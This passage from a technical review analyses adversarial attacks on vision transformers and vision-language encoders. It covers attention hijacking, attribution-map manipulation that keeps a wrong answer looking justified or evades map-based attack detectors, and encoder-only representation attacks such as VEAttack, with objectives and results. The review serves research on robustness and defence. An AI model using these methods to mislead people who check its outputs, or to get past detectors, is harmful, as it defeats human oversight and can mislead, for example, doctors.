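Lu and colleagues then restored either the clean attention weights or the clean values in the attacked encoder, and left the other altered. Each restoration removed much of the change in the encoder's output and in the robot's actions. This is good evidence that captured attention was a cause of the damage, and that it needed corrupted values to have its full effect. The damage also spread through attention. Less than 1% of the squared change lay outside the patch's own area before the attention layer, compared with 71% after it. The positions outside the patch had by then shifted in nearly the same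 direction by nearly the same amount.

TAPDreamer's objective only maximises the change in the encoder's output and contains no attention term. Gradient attacks can therefore exploit attention without explicitly targeting it, at least when the pixels in the patch can take any value. However, the encoder is not a ViT and has only one attention layer.

The cause of an error in a ViT is hard to infer from a single attention map. Some of Lovisotto and colleagues' successful attacks barely changed the last layer's attention, because an attack can act in any layer. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) also found that the tokens with the most attention can lie outside the attacked region.

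Concentrated attention may still be a sign of vulnerability. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in a ViT's last layer. A white-box PGD attack did less damage to the model's ability to locate abnormal regions on scans with more widely spread attention. This is a correlation, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The paper's proof does not show that spread-out attention makes attacks harder, because it gives an upper limit on the input change an attacker needs, and showing that would require a lower limit.

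### Which objectives need only the encoder

The table shows what an attacker would need to compute each objective, whatever access the experiments assumed.

| Attack | Parts of the model needed | Labels or outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-Fool, attention loss only | Layers up to the attacked attention layer | None |
| Attention-Fool, combined loss | Whole model | Correct label or target class |
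| Patch-Fool | Whole classifier | Correct label |
| Alam and colleagues, pointers only | Weights of the deformable transformer and the layers before it | None |
| Alam and colleagues, with a patch that raises the detector's error | Whole detector and its training loss | Correct boxes and labels |
| Jayasundara and colleagues | Layers up to the last encoder layer | Detections on the clean image |
| TAPDreamer | Encoder | None |

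A grey-box attacker could adapt the attack from Jayasundara and colleagues by choosing the tokens another way, such as with a separate detector. The attacker cannot use the combined losses or objectives that involve the user's words. For instance, *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) increases the attention from the relevant words in a robot's instruction to an adversarial patch, which requires access to the layers that process text and image tokens together.

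*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested attention objectives in the grey-box setting. Attacking attention worked better than attacking the embedding against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on local detail, but worse against classification and retrieval.

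## Changing the attribution map, with or without the answer

People use an attribution map to check an answer. A radiologist who gets the label "pneumonia" with a map of the chest X-ray can see whether the map highlights the affected part of the lung. An attack can change the answer, the map, both or neither, and each outcome affects the radiologist differently.

| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
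|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same** | The check works as usual, but the patch tokens may still be corrupted in ways that matter for another question. | The person may reject a correct answer or act on the wrong part of the image. |
| **Answer changes** | The map highlights the expected region, so the person has a reason to trust a wrong answer. | An odd map may reveal the attack. A plausible one would seem to justify the error. |

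Attacks that aim only to change the answer often change the attribution map too. Gu and colleagues, for example, found that rollout maps shifted towards adversarial patches. Other attacks include the map in their objective.

### Same answer, different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced this kind of attack on convolutional image classifiers. With white-box access, they searched within a pixel budget for the perturbation that changed the map most without changing the predicted label. One version lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third raised the scores in a chosen region. In one example with a budget of 8/255, the third version shifted the map's focus from a correctly labelled truck to a cloud above it.

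Random noise also changed the maps considerably. With noise at 8/255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. The noise mostly rearranged scores locally and left the overall shape of the map intact, whereas the attacks moved it. Low overlap between top pixels is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless it is compared with the overlap under noise.

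*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports a stronger form of control, an attack that could make the map resemble any target map while keeping all class probabilities nearly the same.

This is possible because a gradient map shows the slope of the score, while the answer depends on the score itself. Suppose that an image has two pixels, u and v, and that the score is

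S = u + 50v²

At u = v = 0, the score is 0 and the slopes are 1 for u and 0 for v, so the map gives u all the importance. Lowering u by 0.02 and raising v by 0.02 leaves the score at 0, since −0.02 + 50 × 0.0004 = 0, but changes the slopes to 1 and 2. The map then gives two-thirds of the importance to v.

For a small perturbation δ of a real image, the two changes are approximately

change in score ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

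change in gradient ≈ Hδ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes change. The attacker looks for a δ that makes Hδ large while the terms in the first line stay small or cancel out. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient map never changes.

The 2019 paper describes the same effect geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Moving along a curved surface keeps the output constant but changes the gradient's direction. The paper's upper limit on the change in the map is proportional to the surface's curvature and to the distance moved.

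Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the large number of pixels, because many tiny changes can add up. They illustrate this with a single neuron, but the map doesn't change in that example because the attack multiplies every pixel's slope by the same factor, which cancels out when they normalise the map to sum to one. In deeper networks, the slopes can change by different amounts. They found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the score fastest.

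Rollout maps do not use gradients, but they can also change with little change in the output, because attention can move between tokens with similar value vectors.

### Evidence from vision transformers

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, attacked a ViT-B/16 and a convolutional ResNet-18 using only the models' predictions and attribution maps. If a model's second choice for a photograph of a dog is "cat", the attacker takes a picture that the model confidently classifies as a cat, finds the pixels that matter most in that picture's map, and faintly blends them into the dog photograph. This changed gradient-based maps more than Gaussian noise did, and the effect was larger on the ViT.

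Their measure sums the changes over all pixels, so it does not show whether the map moved to a different object. Blending weights of 0.03 to 0.15 can change a colour value by up to about 8 to 38 levels out of 255, so the stronger settings far exceed the usual perturbation limits.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ViTs. Its attack, X-Shift, targets a map that scores each patch by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the patch and of a text, such as "cat". The attack pulls a set of patches towards a target text, such as "ground", and pushes the others away from it. Another loss term keeps the class token's prediction at the original label. Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box because the attacker does not know the training data, but it needs gradients, which an attacker can compute from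 CLIP's public weights.

To measure the change, they compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack using intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Lower values mean more change.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
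| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

In these results, the attribution map changed only partly. If two sets of equal size share a fraction f of their patches, their IoU is f/(2 − f), so an IoU of 0.450 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed the same, and 0.867 means that about 93% did. The experiments also lack a comparison with random noise.

The evidence that the answers stayed the same is less direct than it seems. No class probability changed by more than 0.004 in these tests, but when Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary label-flipping attacks for comparison, shifts as small as 0.0014 changed the label. The probabilities were probably spread so evenly across the labels that tiny shifts could change their order.

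That comparison does report directly whether the label changed. At 4/255, X-Shift kept the label on both models tested, with IoUs of 0.225 on ViT-L/14 and 0.500 on ViT-B/32. The label-flipping attacks changed the maps more, with IoUs between 0.059 and 0.385, but they had 32 times the pixel budget. Each model's test used a single pair of concepts, such as "airplane" and "ground".

It is also unclear which part of X-Shift moves the map. The paper attributes most of the change to the map term, but in its table the map changed least when the attack used that term alone (an IoU of 0.818) and most when the attack left it out (0.724). The version without it still contained another term that favoured the target text, so the test does not identify the cause. X-Shift shows that an attacker can rearrange a CLIP map to some extent without changing the label, but it is weak evidence that an attacker can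 move the map wherever they like.

Transfer between CLIP models was uneven. Images optimised on ViT-B/32 changed ViT-B/16's maps (IoU 0.588) almost as much as ViT-B/32's own (IoU 0.575). Images optimised on ViT-L/14 barely changed ViT-B/32's maps (IoU 0.857).

### A wrong answer with a new map

A-SAGE, which Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, tries to change the answer and the map together. The attacker needs white-box access to a surrogate ViT and minimises

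L = L_class + 0.4 · L_attention + 0.6 · L_relevance

The classification term lowers the score and probability of the correct class and its lead over the other classes.

The attention term spreads attention out by raising its entropy, −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ, where aⱼ is a token's attention weight on token j. The entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 8 bits if the attention is spread equally across 256 tokens. The attack averages the entropy over all tokens, heads and layers.

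The relevance term uses a map from AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation designed for transformers. The attacker computes the map for the clean image and marks the highest-scoring patches as key patches. The attack then lowers the average relevance of the key patches and raises that of the rest.

Zheng and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 12 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows what percentage of the images made on each surrogate fooled each model, for four of the models tested. DeiT-Dis is a version of DeiT trained to imitate another network, and CaiT, ConViT and TNT are other transformer designs.

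| Surrogate | ViT-B | DeiT-B | TNT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 99.8 (white-box) | 46.0 | 40.6 | 21.6 |
| DeiT-Dis | 67.1 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 43.8 |
| CaiT-S | 79.4 | 91.2 | 81.5 | 49.7 |
| ConViT-B | 54.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 27.3 |

The main figures in the abstract come from CaiT-S, the best of these surrogates. When ViT-B was the surrogate, FDAP, an earlier attack aimed only at the answer, did better on both DeiT-B (56.8%) and ResNet-50 (37.1%).

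An ablation on DeiT-Dis suggests that the attention and relevance terms also help images transfer. Adding both raised the average success rate on ViTs from 76.0% to 83.0%, and adding either one alone raised it to about 80%. The 83.0% includes the surrogate, which the attack always fooled. Without the surrogate, the average is 80.6%. The ablation does not measure how each term affected the maps.

The attack changed the relevance maps. On the white-box models, the cosine similarity between the maps before and after the attack clustered around zero. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the new maps are coherent and seem to justify the wrong answer. In their main example, a ViT-B mistakes an espresso for eggnog and attends to the pale froth, which would suit eggnog. But in the same example, DeiT-Dis gives a wrong answer while its attention drifts into the background.

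The objective gives little reason to expect a convincing map for the wrong answer. Throughout the attack, the relevance term uses the map for the correct class, which is not the map a user would normally see beside a wrong label. The attention term also favours spread-out attention over a clear focus. A similarity near zero shows only that the map differs from the original, which can be as true of noise as of a plausible false explanation. The claim that the false maps transfer to other models also relies on example images, because the success rates count only wrong answers.

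### A wrong answer with the old map

Some systems use attribution maps to detect adversarial images, assuming that an attack disturbs the map. An attacker can respond by preserving the map. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes an earlier attack, ADV², as first changing the label, then pushing the map back towards the clean one while holding the wrong label fixed. The second step is the problem Ghorbani and colleagues posed, with the clean map as the target.

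AdViT, from Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, applies this idea to ViTs. The attacker minimises

L = L_class + 10 · Σᵢ (m̃ᵢ − mᵢ)²

where mᵢ and m̃ᵢ are the clean and attacked map scores for patch i. The classification term is meant to make the answer wrong at every depth of the network. To do this, it applies the model's final classifier to the output of every layer and averages the losses. (As printed, minimising this term would make the correct class more likely, presumably because of a sign error.)

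Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested two kinds of map. Transformer Interpreter combines relevance propagation with attention gradients for a particular class. IA-RED² adds small trained modules to the ViT that score how informative each patch token is, so the model can drop the less useful ones.

With white-box access and a budget of about 8/255, AdViT fooled all nine classifiers on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The IoU between the regions highlighted before and after the attack was above 0.8 for both kinds of map. If the two regions are equal in size, they share at least 89% of their area. Ordinary PGD produced a much lower IoU, so the map term seems to matter. Preserving the IA-RED² map was harder, and on most models the wrong answers had lower confidence.

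The attack often failed to transfer without further queries. With the class-specific map, images made on DeiT-B fooled DeiT-T 78% of the time, but ViT-B only 40% and Swin-L 20%. The transfer rate between ViT-B and ViT-L was 81% in one direction and 86% in the other. The maps on the new models still had an IoU above 0.8.

Success rose when the attacker could query the target. The team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered images made on the surrogate and kept those that did better against the target. With the class-specific map, the attack fooled ViT-B and ViT-L on 82% to 100% of images, depending on the surrogate, using 120 to 195 queries on average. The abstract's 100% black-box success rate therefore applies only to the best pairs of models.

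Against four models available through public interfaces, success rates rose from 22–47% to 73–100%. The team reported only success rates, confidence and queries for these models, so the results do not show whether the maps stayed the same. The genetic algorithm scores candidates only by the model's answer and the size of the perturbation, so any resemblance to the clean map must come from the starting images.

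An attack that preserves one kind of attribution map may leave signs of itself in another. The team trained a detector on pairs of maps, one from each method, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked examples. Its success rate was 75%, rising to 80% when the team added the product of the two maps as a third input.

### Which maps a grey-box attacker can target

A-SAGE and AdViT need a classifier's output during optimisation. An attacker who has only the encoder can compute some attribution maps exactly but not others.

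| Map | What the attacker needs | Is the encoder enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention or rollout | Attention weights | Yes |
| CLIP patch–text similarity | CLIP's image and text encoders | Only with the text encoder, which is also public |
| IA-RED² scores | Tokens and the trained scoring modules | Only if the modules are known |
| Class-specific gradients or relevance | The output score and its derivatives | No, the attacker needs a surrogate |
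| Any map that a service returns | Queries | Not needed |

*Protego* (2025) describes a class-specific version of rollout that also multiplies each attention table by its gradient. This gradient depends on how the class score responds to changes in the final tokens, and the encoder alone does not determine that response.

Changing a gradient map with PGD also requires second derivatives, so the attacker needs to know how that response itself changes with the tokens.

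An attacker could train a classifier on the known encoder's tokens and use its score instead. The encoder's part of the gradient would then be exact, and only the classifier's part would be a guess. The transfer results for A-SAGE and AdViT do not test this easier case because they involve different encoders.

For a rollout map, the attacker does not need a surrogate. If r̃ is the rollout map of the attacked image, r* is the map the attacker wants, and Z̃ and Z are the attacked and clean patch tokens, one possible objective is to minimise

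‖r̃ − r*‖² + μ · ‖Z̃ − Z‖²

The number μ sets how strongly the attack preserves the tokens. If the tokens did not change at all, a language model that reads them would not change its answer to any question, even though the attacker had seen neither the question nor the answer. In practice, the attacker can only keep the tokens close to their clean values.

The reverse attack would push the tokens away from their clean values, as VEAttack does, while keeping the rollout map the same. The attacker could not check whether the answer had changed. The experiments with X-Shift, A-SAGE and AdViT tested neither objective, so it is unknown how well either would work within a budget of 4/255.

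Showing users an attribution map can also give an attacker access that the encoder does not provide. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents AttaXAI, which changes a map to resemble any target map using only the returned maps and class probabilities. Like *eXIAA*, it can attack a class-specific map without the model's weights.

### Does a changed map mean changed reasoning?

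An attack that changes an attribution map does not necessarily change how the model reaches its answer. Some maps describe the model's reasoning poorly even on clean images, and a change in one of these maps is weak evidence that the reasoning changed.

Some ViT maps are questionable. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) found that the class token's attention maps in the last layer of an ordinary DeiT-S were mostly sparse and similar across heads. After adversarial training (training on attacked images) at 4/255, the heads responded to different objects and parts. Babadi and Karimipour found that three other attribution methods, ScoreCAM, RISE and a gradient-based one, gave diffuse maps for CLIP even on clean images. This weakens their claim that X-Shift also changed the explanations from those methods.

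The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that a form of relevance propagation agreed with the ground truth better than rollout or Grad-CAM did. But even a map that outlines an object perfectly may be unfaithful if the model relied on the background.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that someone who controls a model can freely choose its gradients in directions along which natural images do not vary, without changing its output on those images. Two models could therefore give the same answers on every natural image but have very different gradient maps. This result concerns changes to the model, not to the input, but it shows that a gradient map can depend on behaviour that cannot be observed from the model's outputs on natural images.

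Ghorbani and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the changed map may be correct. A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the model is to changes in the image it receives, and the attacked image differs from the original. If the model's sensitivity has changed, the map should change too, and the fragility is in the network.

A more direct test is to cover the highest-scoring patches and measure how much the answer's probability falls, then do the same with the lowest-scoring ones. If the patches highlighted after an attack matter as much as the original ones did before it, the attack has probably changed what the model relies on. If covering them makes little difference, the attack has mainly changed the map. The similarity scores reported for X-Shift, A-SAGE and AdViT only compare maps with other maps, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

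An unchanged map is also ambiguous. When AdViT changes the label of a dog image to "cat" and the map still highlights the animal, the map may be faithful both before and after the attack, because it shows only where the evidence is, and the model could have used the same pixels as evidence for either label.

An attribution map can mislead someone who uses it to check an answer, whether or not the attack changed the model's reasoning. For example, a doctor might examine the wrong part of a scan, or accept a wrong diagnosis because the map looks right.

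## How representation attacks differ from label-flipping attacks

A label-flipping attack targets one output, while a representation attack targets the features from which a system computes all its outputs. Badly distorted features usually lead to wrong labels too, so the two attacks often have similar results. But a large change in the features may leave the label correct, and a small one can be enough to flip it.

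### An example with two numbers

Suppose that an encoder describes each image with only two numbers. A classifier answers "cat" if the first number is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and ignores the second number. One cat photograph has the features (2, 1). An attack that moves them to (2, −5) reduces their cosine similarity to the clean features to

(2 · 2 − 1 · 5) / (√5 · √29) = −0.08

VEAttack minimises this similarity, so the attack was very successful by that measure. But the first number is still 2, and the classifier still outputs "cat".

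Another cat photograph has the features (0.1, 3), close to the boundary between the two classes. Moving them to (−0.1, 3) leaves the similarity at 0.998 but changes the answer to "dog". This change has a length of 0.2, compared with 6 for the one that left the label unchanged.

Suppose a second component reads only the sign of the second number, to decide whether the photograph shows an indoor scene. Its answer changes when (2, 1) moves to (2, −5), but not when (0.1, 3) moves to (−0.1, 3). An attacker who only wants to fool the cat–dog classifier should look for the small change that crosses its boundary. An attacker who does not know which components read the features has reason to prefer a large change, because it is more likely to affect at least one of them.

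Cosine similarity also depends on where the features are centred. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) note that the features of some public encoders are not centred on zero. If the encoder in the example added 10 to every number, the same attack would move (12, 11) to (12, 5), and the similarity would be 0.94 instead of −0.08. Pulfer and colleagues therefore subtract the average features of a set of training images before computing the similarity. Without this step, the same similarity on two encoders may reflect different amounts of damage.

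### From wrong labels to wrong features

Attacks on features go back at least to Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They called earlier adversarial examples "label adversaries" and their own "feature adversaries". Their attack starts from a source photograph and a guide photograph, and solves

minimise ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x_guide)‖², with every colour value of x̃ within 10/255 of the source

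Here φ gives the activations at a chosen layer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this attack modifies an existing label-flipping attack to target a hidden layer instead of the output. The targeted attack by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, has much the same form but uses CLIP's image embedding in place of φ.

A representation attack can also be a very effective label-flipping attack. Sabour and colleagues attacked several convolutional classifiers to which they had full access. On Caffenet, the main one, the attack reduced the distance to the guide at a late layer to an average of about 12% of its original value. The objective included no labels, but in a test with 100 random pairs of photographs, Caffenet gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's.

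The two kinds of attack had different effects inside the network. Sabour and colleagues used intersection over union to measure the overlap between the units active for the source image and those active for the attacked image. The table gives this overlap as a percentage.

| Layer | Label adversary | Feature adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94 | 78 |
| Third convolutional layer | 85 | 60 |
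| Fifth convolutional layer | 70 | 33 |
| Late fully connected layer | 39 | 12 |

The label adversaries preserved much more of the original processing than the feature adversaries did, especially in the middle layers. The feature adversaries' internal representations also resembled those of natural images more closely. In 71% of cases, the attacked image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours at the late layer.

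Label adversaries are commonly explained by networks responding almost linearly to small changes, so that many tiny changes add up. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explains feature adversaries by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the source image. Perturbations computed from this approximation never reduced the distance to the guide's features below 80% of its original value, whereas those computed from the real network reduced it to 50% or less at most layers. The attack also worked on networks with random weights, which suggests that the architecture contributes to the weakness. It was less reliable on a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, where it easily matched the guide's class scores but often failed to match the guide's features at the layer before them.

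Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, asked how much information about the clean image survives a label-flipping attack. They used feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. Inverting the late features of an image attacked with PGD produced a picture very similar to the one produced from the clean features, so the features still described the original scene even though the network's label had changed.

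The FDA attack needs neither a label nor a guide. At each layer, it lowers the activations that were above the local average in the clean image and raises those below it. In the layer before ResNet-152's classifier, the cosine distance from the clean features was 0.81 after FDA and between 0.37 and 0.60 after three versions of PGD. The gap was much smaller on Inception-V3, where the distance was 0.55 after FDA and between 0.41 and 0.51 after PGD.

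### Access and objective are separate choices

White-box attackers can target features, as Sabour and colleagues did. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did the same on ViTs in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*. Their attack, FDAP, shrinks the difference between each token and the average token in several middle layers. If the differences reached zero, all the tokens would be identical and the network could no longer tell one part of the image from another. FDAP's objective contains no label, although Zheng and colleagues measured its success by counting wrong labels when they compared it with A-SAGE.

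A grey-box attacker can also use a label-flipping attack. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built by fine-tuning a public Inception-V3 classifier for two million steps. They used only the original classifier to craft the attack. PGD against the classifier's own label, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 10 steps, reduced the captioner's CIDEr score from 103.2 to 48.0. FDA, a representation attack, reduced it to 4.9 with the same access, budget and number of steps.

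| Access to the victim | Label or answer in the objective | Features in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Full | PGD against ViT classifiers (Mahmood and colleagues) | Feature adversaries (Sabour and colleagues); FDAP on its white-box model (Gao and colleagues) |
| Partial | PGD on the captioner's original classifier (Ganeshan and colleagues) | FDA on the same classifier; VEAttack (Mei and colleagues) |

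FDA and PGD differ only in their objective, so the objective, rather than the attacker's access to the model, accounts for the large difference in their results. Comparisons of VEAttack with white-box attacks are less useful for isolating this effect because they change both the objective and the access.

Greater access cannot make the best possible attack weaker, because a white-box attacker can ignore the language model and use VEAttack's objective. If a grey-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box attack used a poor objective or a poor search.

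### Reach across tasks

Label-flipping attacks extend to vision-language models, where the attacker lowers the probability of the correct caption or answer instead of the correct class. Mei and colleagues made adversarial images with full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They then tested images optimised for one task on the other tasks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

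| Attack | Optimised for | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD | COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD | VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD | OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | No task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

The attack optimised for VQAv2 left about half of the captioning score intact. VEAttack did more damage than each APGD attack on the tasks that the APGD attack was not optimised for. On both question-answering benchmarks, however, the white-box attack optimised for that benchmark was clearly stronger than VEAttack.

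Task-specific attacks still affected other tasks to some extent, and not always the most similar task. The caption attack damaged OK-VQA much more than the VQAv2 attack did. A caption mentions several things in the image, so suppressing it may require broader changes than suppressing a one-word answer, but the experiment did not test this.

Pulfer and colleagues propose a measure of how close a task-agnostic attack comes to a task-specific one:

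η = 100 · (clean score − score after the task-agnostic attack) / (clean score − score after the task-specific attack)

An η of 0 means no damage, and 100 means as much damage as the task-specific attack. For the scores in the table, η is 73 on VQAv2, 84 on OK-VQA and 106 on captions. The value above 100 shows that η depends on how strong the comparison attack is. A stronger white-box attack reduced the COCO score to 3.1, which would lower η for captions to 96.

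Pulfer and colleagues attached separate classification and segmentation components to a frozen DINOv2, a public ViT trained without labels. Both kinds of attack had the same average distortion, a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 colour levels out of 255. In the example they show, attacks on one component had limited effect on the other, while the attack on the features disrupted both.

Label-flipping attacks should do best when the task is classification. Mei and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 7.3% under VEAttack and to 1.3% under a label-based attack, reductions of 87.6% and 97.8%. Their text makes the difference look smaller because it pairs the 97.8% with a 93.0% reduction for VEAttack that was measured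 at 8/255.

Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, have ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. VEAttack left accuracy at 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.2% on EuroSAT, while the label-based attack reduced it to 2.1% and 0.0%. An attack that only destroys the evidence a classifier uses should leave its accuracy near the level of guessing. To get far below that level, an attack has to push predictions consistently away from the correct class, and including the label in the objective makes it do so.

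VEAttack also lowered accuracy more than an attack on the class token, which left 12.3% accuracy, even though this classifier reads only the class token. Corrupted patch tokens affect the class token through attention. The loss may also explain part of the difference, since the class-token attack used squared Euclidean distance and VEAttack used cosine similarity.

Mei and colleagues also tested VEAttack on image–text retrieval, comparing it with two attacks designed for that task. Under each of the three attacks, CLIP failed to rank the correct match first in more than 99.8% of searches. On a benchmark where a CLIP-based system locates the object that a phrase describes, VEAttack reduced accuracy from 48.2% to 27.1% at 2/255. The results do not include accuracy for random object selection, so it is hard to tell how much of the system's ability remained.

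### Cost

Mei and colleagues measured or estimated how long several attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B would take to run on full datasets with one GPU. The ensemble combines white-box attacks.

| Attack | Access | COCO (CIDEr) | COCO time (hours) | TextVQA (%) | TextVQA time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | White-box | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble | White-box | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
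| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Grey-box | 12.2 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | Grey-box | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | Grey-box | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The headline claim of an eightfold time saving compares the ensemble with VEAttack run for 50 steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 100 steps at 4/255, VEAttack was about five times as fast as the ensemble on COCO. The white-box times are also extrapolations from a subset of the images.

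The ensemble was slower but stronger. It reduced accuracy on TextVQA to zero, while VEAttack left it at about 10% even with the larger budget. An attacker who has full access and cares about one known question may well find the extra time worthwhile.

A representation attack saves time by leaving out a large language model, so it saves little against an ordinary classifier, where the part after the encoder may be a single small layer. Grey-box attacks can also be slow even when they avoid the language model. VT-Attack does so, but it ran for ten times as many steps as VEAttack's 100-step version and took longer than any of the white-box attacks.

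VEAttack's time advantage also grows with the number of tasks, because one attacked image can be reused for all of them. In another of Mei and colleagues' runs, VEAttack took about 52 minutes for 500 COCO images, or about 6 seconds per image. At the relative speeds in the table, the ensemble would need about 30 seconds per image. For ten different questions about one image, ten separate ensemble attacks would take about five minutes, while VEAttack would still take about 6 seconds. A white-box attacker could instead optimise one image against all ten questions together, but would have to know them in advance.

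### Kinds of error

A wrong label can be nearly right, such as "terrier" for a hound. The usual success rate counts this the same as "teapot".

Ganeshan and colleagues introduced two measures that distinguish these errors. Both use rankings of all the classes by the model's confidence before and after the attack, and both are averaged over the misclassified images. The new label's old rank is a large number if the model considered the new label very unlikely before the attack. The old label's new rank is a large number if the attack removed most of the support for the original answer. The table shows white-box results for ResNet-152, which has 1,000 classes, at 4/255 with 5 steps.

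| Attack | Images fooled (%) | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, closing the gap to the nearest rival class | 99.6 | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 99.5 | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 88.2 | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7 | 413 | 380 |

FDA had a slightly lower success rate than two of the PGD attacks, but it was the only attack that both produced very different labels and pushed the original label far down the model's ranking. PGD against the nearest rival usually just replaced the label with another of the model's top candidates. PGD towards the least likely class produced labels even more different than FDA's, but the original label still ranked about 90th out of 1,000. The ordering of the attacks varied somewhat between networks.

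For captions, the evidence is qualitative. Mei and colleagues show outputs of LLaVA-1.5-7B for a few images. After the white-box APGD attack, the wrong captions kept parts of the original scene, such as "in the water", "running" and "spraying water". After VEAttack, the captions described things unrelated to the picture. One would expect this if an attack on the output changes some important words, while an attack on the features removes information about the scene those words describe.

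A few chosen examples cannot establish how common each kind of error is. The attacks also differed in strength, with COCO scores of 13.1 for APGD and 7.1 for VEAttack, so APGD's captions may have kept more of the scene only because the attack was weaker. The ensemble attack, which reached 3.1, would be a better test. If its captions were also unrelated to the original scene, that would suggest that an attack's strength matters more than its objective. Counting the original objects that each caption still mentions, at equal CIDEr scores, would give a clearer answer.

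Ganeshan and colleagues' captioning results offer some numerical support. SPICE, which scores a caption's objects and relations, fell from 18.1 to 9.6 under PGD and 2.0 under FDA. The PGD attack targeted the original classifier's label, not the words of the caption, so it is a different label-flipping attack from Mei and colleagues' APGD.

### Scores need a no-image baseline

Many scores stay well above zero even when the image contains no useful information, so a model can lose all its ability without its score dropping by 100%. Ganeshan and colleagues measured this by giving their captioner white noise. The table compares those scores with the results of the grey-box FDA attack. The last column divides the attack's drop in score by the difference between the clean score and the noise score.

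| Score | Clean | White noise | FDA | Drop from clean | Share of the possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 103.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 95% | 98% |
| SPICE | 18.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 89% | 94% |
| METEOR | 25.6 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 61% | 88% |
| BLEU-1 | 71.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 44% | 94% |
| ROUGE-L | 53.6 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 43% | 94% |

Relative to noise, FDA removed nearly all of the model's ability on every measure. By percentage drop, the loss appears to be less than half on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, but BLEU-1 counts matching single words, and almost any two English captions share words such as "a" and "of".

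The same correction may apply to VEAttack. Mei and colleagues interpret its moderate 45.8% drop in ROUGE-L on COCO, from 56.6 to 30.7, as a sign that some of the captions' structure survived. If LLaVA's score on noise were similar to Show-and-Tell's 29.3, the attack would have caused about 95% of the possible drop, and the surviving structure would be what any English caption has. But the two models may differ, and the paper's tables contain no noise baseline for LLaVA.

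Baselines matter even more for question answering. On VQAv2, VEAttack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 74.5% to 38.4%, a relative drop of 48%. If LLaVA could answer 20% of the questions without the image, the attack would have removed 66% of the benefit of seeing it. If LLaVA could answer 35%, the figure would be 91%. The claim that VEAttack hurts captioning more than question answering therefore depends partly on LLaVA's accuracy without the image, which nobody measured in these experiments.

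POPE's yes-or-no questions are an extreme case. If LLaVA-1.5-7B ignored the image and always answered "yes", its F1 score would fall from 84.5 to 66.7, a drop of only 21%.

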